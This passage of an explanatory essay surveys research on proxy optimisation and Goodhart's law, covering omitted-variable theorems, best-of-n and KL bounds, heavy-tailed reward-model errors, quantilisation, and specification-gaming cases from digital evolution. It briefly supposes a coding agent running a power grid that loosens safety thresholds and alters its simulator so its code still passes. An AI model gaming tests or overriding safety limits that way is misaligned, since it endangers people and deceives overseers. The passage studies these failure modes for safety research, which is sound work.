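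Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every variable the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one of them were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a variable that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the state could not have been final.

This is Russell's statement with the missing condition added. Because the cost increases with every variable, each competes with all the others. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that these assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could miss this. The assumption that variables compete is close to the truth for some real systems. For example, a post that fills a slot in a social media feed keeps another post out. The assumption fits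 a chatbot's honesty less well, since honesty lowers approval of the chatbot only when the truth is unwelcome.

Minimising the omitted variables can be disastrous, and the second theorem gives conditions under which it is. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and reach at least a given level of true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every such level, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level. If this holds, and some omitted variable can fall far enough, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any level, however low. They also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

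Compactness follows, for example, if each variable has diminishing returns, as in the nine-unit case, and some technical conditions hold. Each further increase in a variable then adds less value for the resources it uses, so a trade that is worth making at first eventually becomes a bad one.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four variables can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since these are easier to measure. As the system optimises, true value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same eventually happens whichever two variables the designers choose.

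The loss in this example is moderate, though. The highest total the limit allows is 20, with 5 of each variable. Optimising a proxy that counts only two of the variables, equally, gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The recommender illustrates the rise and fall, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem.

### When is maximising a proxy harmful?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth mainly criticises the claim of unlimited loss. He argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

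Compactness is too weak a condition because the theorem needs an omitted variable that can fall a long way. Suppose the law keeps *c* from falling below 1. The search then stops at (4, 4, 1), with a true value of 2.77. This is below the best possible 3.30 but well above the starting 1.95, so the owner does better by maximising a bad proxy than by doing nothing. Compactness still holds, because its definition doesn't involve such floors.

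It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. For example, the product *a* × *b* × *c* ranks the nine-unit splits in the same order as the sum of logarithms. It rises from 7 to 27, then falls to 16, to about 2, and on towards zero. Value still collapses, but the loss now has a limit, so compactness fails and the theorem no longer applies. Neth makes the same point with a different function, and adds that unbounded measures of value cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

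For real systems, this means that unbounded loss is the wrong thing to look for. A firm can't lose more customers than it has. Losing them all would ruin it, whether or not the loss counts as infinite, which depends mostly on the choice of scale.

Neth proposes two conditions that depend less on the scale. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state has at least one omitted variable above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't give the best result, because it drives all the omitted variables to their minimum. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted variable is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that variable at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

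With *c* protected at 1, the nine-unit example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best split is (3, 3, 3). Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting split, even with the same proxy and limits. From (1, 1, 7) it does not, and the owner gains about 0.8 in true value. From (2, 2, 5) it does, because maximising the proxy lowers true value from 3.00 to 2.77. Maximising a crude measure is therefore more dangerous when things are already going fairly well than when they are badly out of balance.

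Sometimes optimising a proxy does no harm, whatever the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, two variables share a budget of 5 and the true value is *x* + 2*y*. A proxy that counts only *y* puts the whole budget into *y*. This pushes *x* to its minimum, but it also maximises the true value, because each unit of *y* adds twice as much as a unit of *x*.

Actual Balance is also easier to judge in practice than compactness. Neth imagines a university department that measures its research by counting papers. At first the count and research quality may rise together, but later the members flood journals with versions of the same paper. To apply the condition, they only need to ask whether some number of insignificant papers, however large, would be better than the research they do now. If not, maximising the count will eventually do harm. The theorems describe where full maximisation ends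 but don't give a rate, so a department that stops pushing the count after a year may never reach the point of harm.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot could keep every omitted variable constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true value. But this can rule out every improvement. If *c* has to stay at 7, only two units remain for *a* and *b*, which already have one each, and the owner is stuck at 1.95. In a changing world, the rule can also produce odd behaviour. A NeurIPS referee gives the example of a tree whose height isn't in the proxy, which the robot would have to keep cutting as it grew.

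Their other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot will wreck an omitted variable for a trivial gain, since the only safe response is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted variable only to increase those in the proxy. At each revision, the person puts into the proxy the variables where a little more of the resource would add most to true value. With nine units split (1, 1, 7), those are *a* and *b*. The robot increases them until an extra unit would be equally valuable in all three uses, which happens at (3, 3, 3), and then the person stops it. The robot must also work slowly enough for the person to react.

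The same referee objects that choosing the most sensitive variables requires knowing the true value, and that a designer who knew the true value could use it as the objective. Neth makes a similar objection and points out that people use proxies because some variables are difficult or impossible to measure.

He prefers a weaker rule, which is to maximise the best proxy available, stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to judge when effects take years to appear or have several causes. With AI, the rule also requires that people can switch the system off.

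The NeurIPS summary of the reviews records a concern about whether the results apply to real settings. One referee rejected the setup, arguing that it assumes an AI that can take arbitrary actions, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test each objective before use. This objection applies less to today's coding agents, which can change much of the software around them. The assumption that the robot raises the proxy as far as possible is harder to defend, because developers usually stop training long before that point.

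### How much must a safe proxy contain?

The results so far concern proxies that leave something out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) let the proxy depend on everything and ask how much information about what people want it must contain. In their model, a designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The score is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

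They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the result of acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The other is the result of skilfully pursuing an objective unrelated to anything the designer wants. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two, so the danger comes from skilfully pursuing the wrong objective.

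Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy carries at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, roughly the value of pursuing an unrelated objective. The KL divergence, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The distributions here are those of two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For the most attainable outcome, *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If *p* is one in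 a million, the designer has to supply roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will be unreachable.

The bound can be large or small. With a threshold of 0.5 and one in a million for both $\varepsilon$ and *p*, it is about 9 million bits, a little over a megabyte, which is no obstacle. But for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes to choose from. If the proxy counts power cuts and passed tests, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresees this can forbid it but, like Yudkowsky's cauldron owner, faces too many such failures to list in advance.

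The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups whose members all have the same value, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* could still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption seems doubtful for a power grid. No operator could produce one exact year of sensor readings on demand, but a competent one can nearly always avoid a major blackout for a year. If an agent can reach a good group that reliably, the multiplier 1/*p* drops from billions to about one, and most of the bound disappears.

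Both theorems also assume that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable. But the present state of the world is attainable, and people often value much of it.

The assumption of full maximisation matters at least as much, and Marklund and colleagues relax it themselves. They consider an agent that picks its plan at random from a distribution *P*, chosen to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy score}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

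where $P_0$ spreads its choices evenly over the best of the uninformed plans. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to zero, the agent behaves almost as if it had no objective, and as λ grows it moves further from $P_0$ in pursuit of a high score.

They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will beat the uninformed baseline. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", requires only that some of the uninformed plans may turn out better than others in the actual world. Under light pressure, the agent mostly chooses among plans that are harmless on average, and even a vague hint about what people want makes the better ones a little more likely. Heavy pressure would lead it to rare plans on which the proxy is badly wrong.

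Developers already limit the pressure in similar ways. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a language model for moving away from its pretrained version, or they stop training early. They then usually deploy it with its weights frozen, so it is no longer explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe, since it might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

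Their theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. The improvement could be tiny, and the proof doesn't show how to find the right pressure for a proxy that a company already has. The safe amount of pressure also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially how common very large errors are. A designer would have to find that amount without being able to measure true value directly.

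## How much search does it take before results turn strange or harmful?

The effect of optimisation pressure is easiest to calculate for best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* candidates, such as a language model's answers to the same question, and keeping the one with the highest score.

Strangeness again means improbability under the human prior, represented here by a model that imitates people. The relevant probability is for a *kind* of solution, such as "opens the jar with explosives", and not for one exact wording. There are so many ways to word a page that any particular page of text is very improbable, even an ordinary one.

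### One round of selection

Suppose one in a billion of the model's answers is of some strange kind. Best-of-*n* can return such an answer only if one of the *n* draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most *n* in a billion. Best-of-1,000,000 therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning that kind of answer. This is true for any objective, even one designed to reward exactly that kind.

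The same limit follows from a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive for the case where no two answers have equal scores. If a share $F$ of the model's answers score no higher than answer *y*, and a share $F^-$ score strictly lower, then best-of-*n* returns *y* with probability

$$F^n - (F^-)^n \;\le\; n\,(F - F^-)$$

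and $F - F^-$ is just the probability that the model gives *y* in a single draw. So selection can make an answer, or any kind of answer, at most *n* times as likely as it was.

The limit is less reassuring if there are many kinds of strange solution. If there are a thousand, each with a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability is one in a million. If they all outscore every ordinary solution, best-of-1,000,000 returns one of them about 63% of the time. The chance that best-of-*n* returns something strange therefore depends on the total probability, under the human prior, of all the strange solutions that outscore the ordinary ones.

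Most of the benefit of selection also comes from the first few draws. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-*n* answer beats a single draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, as judged by the score used to select it. That ceiling is 91% for best-of-10, so someone who only wants answers that usually beat the model's first attempt has little reason to draw a million.

### Selecting again from the winners

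The calculation changes if each round of selection starts from the results of the last. Suppose a developer runs best-of-1,000 many times, trains a new model to produce the winners in a single draw, and then runs best-of-1,000 on the new model. If the retraining is perfect, the two rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,000,000. When a share $F$ of the original model's answers score below some level, a share $F^{1000}$ of the first round's winners do, and a share $(F^{1000})^{1000} = F^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of the second round's. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-$10^{30}$.

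If each round uses 10,000 winners as training examples, all ten rounds take 100 million draws. Nobody could make $10^{30}$ draws directly. If the one-in-a-billion kind of answer outscores everything else, it makes up one in a million of the winners after the first round, one in a thousand after the second, 63% after the third and almost all after the fourth.

Real methods work along these lines. Sessa and colleagues' *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to give in one draw what best-of-*n* would have returned, then repeats the process from a starting model that changes during training. *Faster WIND* (2024), which develops the idea further, describes that starting model as a running average, so it lags behind the latest results and the rounds should compound more slowly than in the ideal case. The cross-entropy method, an older technique for control problems, also repeatedly evaluates proposed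 solutions and adapts the distribution they come from. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman analyse it in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (2013).

The $10^{30}$ figure depends heavily on perfect retraining, though. After the first round, the strange kind makes up one in a million of the winners, so a training set of 10,000 winners has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. The new model would then have to reproduce the exact frequency of something missing from its data. In practice it might never produce that kind of answer again, leaving later rounds with none to select. But it might also generalise from the winners it did see and give answers that the original model would practically never have given. The *n*-fold limit doesn't cover those answers, because they come from retraining rather than selection.

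### Distance from the starting model

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a model by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one. For each answer that the new model gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The standard formula for best-of-*n* is

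$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-billion kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1 in 500 million |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1 in a thousand |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.7 | 63% |
| $10^{30}$ | 68.1 | almost certain |

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it gives only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Even if selection makes the better answer certain, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the *n* draws rarely repeat one. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.002 nats. That condition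 usually holds for long texts but never for answers to yes-or-no questions.

How large a divergence does it take to make a one-in-a-billion event happen half the time? The smallest change that does this raises the probability of the event and scales down everything else equally. Its divergence is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-9}} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 9.7 \text{ nats}$$

No method can do it with less. Best-of-*n* needs about 693 million draws and 19.4 nats, because it also favours the better-scoring answers among the ordinary ones.

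Two methods with the same divergence of 9.7 nats can therefore produce strange answers at very different rates. Best-of-43,000 moves a model about that far, and the one-in-a-billion strange kind of answer appears at most once in 23,000 runs. A training method without the *n*-fold limit could move the model equally far and produce that kind half the time. The divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few answers become far more likely. Making the strange kind appear 1% of the time takes only 0.15 nats, less than the divergence of best-of-2. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives limits for the Rényi divergences, a related family of measures that can put more weight on the largest increases. As that weight grows, the limit for best-of-*n* approaches ln *n*, the logarithm of the *n*-fold limit.

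Reinforcement learning has no such limit, even when developers use a KL penalty of strength β to discourage a model from moving away from its starting point. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.05 and one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Actual training falls short of this optimum, partly because rewards can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it or something that leads towards it.

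### When the proxy is partly wrong

None of these figures depends on whether the strange answer is any good. To study harm, write the proxy score as a sum:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{value} + \text{error}$$

Value is what people want from a candidate, and error is the rest of its score. The proxies in the last section failed because they left out variables that competed for the same resources. Here the error can have any source, and the results depend on how it varies from one candidate to the next.

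Suppose that value and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, each then supplies half of any proxy score. The highest-scoring of a million candidates should have a value about 3.4 SD above the mean, and the highest-scoring of $10^{30}$ should have a value about 8 SD above it. The winner's score is on average twice its value, but more search still finds better candidates.

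Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where value and error are related. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If value has variance *a*, error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then the expected value of candidates with very high scores is this share of the score:

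$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

The share is negative if *a* + *c* is negative, which can happen when error varies more than value and tends to be large where value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that value varies more than error. Even without that assumption, a negative share would rarely mislead anyone, because *a* + *c* is also the covariance between the proxy and value, and if it is negative, high scorers are worse than average even under light pressure. With bell curves, the relation between score and expected value is a straight line, so a proxy that is useful under light pressure stays useful under heavy pressure. The rise and fall in the nine-unit example can therefore only happen with some other distribution.

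Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and value does fall towards zero, so the proxy can hardly rank them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the fall is extremely slow for independent bell curves.

### Errors with heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. On a bell curve it thins out very fast. About one result in 3.5 million lies more than 5 SD above the mean, and only about one in $10^{23}$ lies more than 10 SD above it. A *heavy-tailed* distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of exceeding *x* is $1/x^3$, doubling *x* makes exceeding it only eight times rarer. In city sizes and financial returns, for example, extremes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

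Suppose value follows a bell curve with an SD of 1, and the error exceeds *x* with probability $1/x^3$. A candidate with a proxy score of 20 almost certainly has an error of about 20 and an ordinary value, because an error above 20 occurs about once in 8,000 candidates, while even a value of 10, half the score, is almost impossible. In this range, searching for higher scores finds only bigger errors.

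El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how expected value changes as selection gets stricter, for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a heavy-tailed error whose spread is only 1/256 of the value's. Expected value first rises, then drops sharply to that of a candidate picked at random. Over part of this range, higher scores go with lower value, because a low-value candidate needs a larger error to get past the threshold, and heavy-tailed errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin.

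In that example, the error is independent of value, so candidates with extreme scores end up no better or worse than random ones. The search is harmful only compared with stopping at the best point along the way. Much worse outcomes require the error to depend on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where expected value falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. The error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, so the highest scores come from them.

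They also simulate a recommendation system whose users drift towards whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, which would look good in most evaluations. But the version with the highest proxy score has a true score of 986, while the best version available has 56,539. Choosing the top proxy scorer from 100,000 versions, a search of about 17 bits, therefore lost more than 98% of the attainable satisfaction. They acknowledge that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

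They use their theorems to suggest a rough rule for how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and value is 0.9, it would be unwise to keep less than about the top half of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This rule is probably too strict in general. In another of their examples, where value is also heavy-tailed, the rule would set the limit at the top 1 in 256, but harm begins only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

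### Does a penalty on distance help?

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is supposed to keep a model close to answers on which the proxy is reliable. The proxy is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and then used as the objective for another model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the penalty works.

Kwa and his co-authors prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some distribution of answers has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. One such distribution makes answers with rewards above some very high level *t* more common, though still rare. If a reward above *x* again has probability $1/x^3$, rewards above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Raising this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence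 of only about 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are as good or bad as before, so average value barely changes if the huge rewards are errors. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though "catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation brings no benefit.

This trick fails when rewards are light-tailed, because a small divergence then allows only a small gain in reward. More encouragingly, they also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then expected value under the best policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

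The same division appears when the optimiser simply keeps everything that scores above a threshold and the threshold keeps rising. Expected value falls back to its starting level if three conditions hold:

- value and error are independent, and value has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible;
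- value's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of *t*, where *t* is the threshold.

If instead the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, and value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit as search increases.

Independence is the doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. They give a neat counterexample to the idea that light tails are enough. Value follows a bell curve with an SD of 1. Candidates within 1 SD of the average have an error with an SD of 2, and all others have no error at all. The error averages zero at every level of value, and nothing is heavy-tailed. But a score of 6 from value alone is about a one-in-a-billion event, while an ordinary candidate with a lucky error gets there far more easily. However high the threshold, expected value therefore never gets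 beyond 1 SD above the average. (Kwa and his co-authors put its limit at zero, but the limit is 1, because among the candidates with an error, those with a higher value pass a high threshold more easily.)

They then test two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Rewards for 16,000 answers from a chatbot look roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail, although the medium-sized model's results for random strings are less clear. A sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also use an algorithm to search for text with unusually high reward. The text it finds is so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The trick with rare, huge rewards therefore doesn't seem to work on these models, though a stronger search might find better examples.

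This result is puzzling because other experiments (covered in the section on language models) have found that optimising a reward model eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are related, so pushing for high error also produces features that people dislike. If so, light tails in a reward model are only weak evidence that it is safe to optimise.

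A developer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This would be a mistake for a stock-trading system, because real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, and once losses passed the cap, a worse crash would not lower the system's reward any further.

### Is there a point at which to stop?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. It distinguishes four regimes, mainly by how heavy-tailed the error is compared with the value.

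| Regime | Effect of more search on expected value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps rising | Value and error both follow bell curves |
| Weak | Levels off | Value between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls | Value between 0 and 1, heavy-tailed error |
| Catastrophic | Falls without limit | Error tail heaviest for the worst candidates |

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't write down what they truly want, so they can't measure the error or its tail. A general-purpose system also has many features that its objective doesn't specify, and the error can grow along any of them. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to restrict what the model can represent.

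It is well supported that nobody knows which regime applies, but not that the strong regime is the default. An error can arise in many ways without having a heavy tail, and the reward models that Kwa and his co-authors measured looked light-tailed. Knowing how heavy the tail is wouldn't settle the question either. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors tend to go with low value, a *lighter* tail makes value collapse faster. Doubling the threshold divides expected value by 4 when the error's tail exponent is 3, and by 16 when it is 5 (a lighter tail).

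Developers also don't have to find the breaking point in advance if they can follow Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse. For example, people could judge samples of a model's answers during training. This works for a gradual decline in ordinary answers but badly for rare disasters, because a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of including something that happens once in 100,000. A fixed limit has the same problem, since a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't know that the limit is below it. The argument supports caution in general better than it supports any particular stopping point.

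### Quantilisation

Another approach is to treat the error as unknown and limit how much any action's probability can increase. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it under the name *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities.

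No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If costs can't be negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost is and however badly the proxy reflects it. For example, if human traders would crash the market once in 10 million trades, a system that imitates them but chooses from the top 1% of actions would crash it at most once in 100,000 trades.

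This is the *n*-fold limit with 1/*q* in place of *n*, so best-of-100 gives the same guarantee as drawing from the top 1%. Taylor showed that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with this limit on cost, but its advantage over best-of-*n* can be small. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, the top 0.1% average about 3.4 SD above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 SD above it.

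A quantiliser asked to fill the cauldron from the last section would probably carry four buckets of water rather than flood the workshop, because people who want a full cauldron carry water far more often than they cause floods. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't build another machine that maximises the score without restraint, as long as such plans are very rare in the base distribution.

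The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if the base actions are already dangerous. If people would cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a limit of 100 times that rate still allows one in ten. The calculation also needs the probabilities of rare actions, which a model may get wrong even if it imitates people well on common ones. The guarantee doesn't ensure any benefit either, because an action can be in the top 1% through error alone.

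Repeated decisions weaken this limit further, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent draws separately from the top tenth at each of ten decisions, a given sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, because the increases multiply, as they do over repeated rounds of best-of-*n*. Drawing once from the top tenth of complete plans keeps the limit at ten, but requires a base distribution over complete plans.

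Quantilisation also gives up most of the benefit of a strong search. If people would propose a particular cure or engineering design once in a billion attempts, a system that draws from the top 1% of proposals will produce it at most 100 times in a billion. The limit depends only on how rare an action is, so it restricts useful surprises as much as harmful ones.

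## What have machines found when they searched hard for designs and game moves?

Since at least the 1990s, engineers have been finding the useful surprises that a quantiliser gives up, along with plenty of results that scored well but were worthless.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a computer search to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit occupied a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire, and 1,800 bits of memory determined its wiring. It had no clock or outside component for timing the tones. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat around 100,000 times more slowly, so many people thought it couldn't be done.

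The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during five half-second bursts of one tone and its average during five bursts of the other. The search started from 50 random configurations and tested each on the real chip. It then kept the best one unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating existing ones, with high scorers more likely to be chosen. Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, over two to three weeks.

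No circuit in the first batch showed any ability at the task. By generation 2,550 the best circuit was making progress, but its output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100 the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady zero for the other. Thompson's search succeeded because each generation built on the last. Picking the best of 250,000 random configurations, a search of about 18 bits, would probably not have produced such a circuit.

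To see how the circuit worked, Thompson froze the output of one cell after another and kept every change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

Thompson didn't try the circuit on another chip, but he moved the design to a different region of the same one, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked over the 10°C range of temperatures it had been exposed to during the search, but did somewhat worse when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. So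 it did depend on local physical quirks, but less than people suggest when they retell this, as they often do, as the story of a circuit that worked on one chip and no other. Its score during the search had never depended on working anywhere but its original location. To fix this, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

He also had a good explanation of why the circuit looked so odd. A human designer can't keep track of every electrical interaction in a chip, so designers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another and reason about each part separately. These rules make it possible to design a circuit on paper. A search that only measures the finished circuit doesn't need them, so it can return designs that break them.

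### An antenna for three satellites

NASA engineers took a similar approach to the antennas for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Hornby, Lohn and Linden describe two evolutionary algorithms. One built an antenna from a branching set of instructions, and the other adjusted a list of numbers. Both scored designs in simulation against the mission's requirements, such as a strong enough signal at the angles where a ground station might be. According to SpaceNews, the initial search started from random designs and took about ten hours.

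The engineers built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues note that the contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, a tidy arrangement of four spiralling wires. The evolved antenna that flew looks more like a bent paper clip. During testing, a change of orbit altered the requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, records that the algorithms needed only minimal changes to produce new designs, and the satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

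This antenna is strange only in appearance. The physics of a bent wire is well known, and engineers can measure the finished antenna in a test chamber, so they can trust it without knowing why each bend is there.

### Falling creatures and weightless landings

Thompson's circuit also appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 mostly first-hand stories from researchers who breed programs, robots or simulated animals inside computers.

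One of the oldest examples comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over, because they moved quickly as they fell. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

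The search can also exploit errors in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the program recorded a crushing stop as one with no force.

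A third case helps explain why high scorers may look unfamiliar. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots with two light sensors, scoring them on reaching a light. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead reached it by spinning in loops, and some drove backwards. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook method needed a delicate balance that only a tiny share provided. Spinning also kept working at higher motor speeds, was less affected by differences between individual robots and left them stuck in corners less often.

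Researchers have rarely checked the claim that few high-scoring solutions look like what a person would propose, but it held for these robots. The human solution was the fragile one, and people presumably preferred it because it is easy to explain.

Lehman and colleagues asked digital-evolution mailing lists for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions to make a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody submitted runs that produced roughly what the designer had in mind, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often strange results occur. Even among the surprises, one of the four categories consists of results that looked familiar, such as soft robots that evolved opposing muscles and stiff, bone-like supports. Peter Bentley used evolution to design a table, scoring designs on criteria such as a flat top, stability and low weight. One of the results was an ordinary table with four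 legs. Human carpenters also have to deal with gravity and provide a flat surface, and these constraints leave fewer good options than the robots had.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

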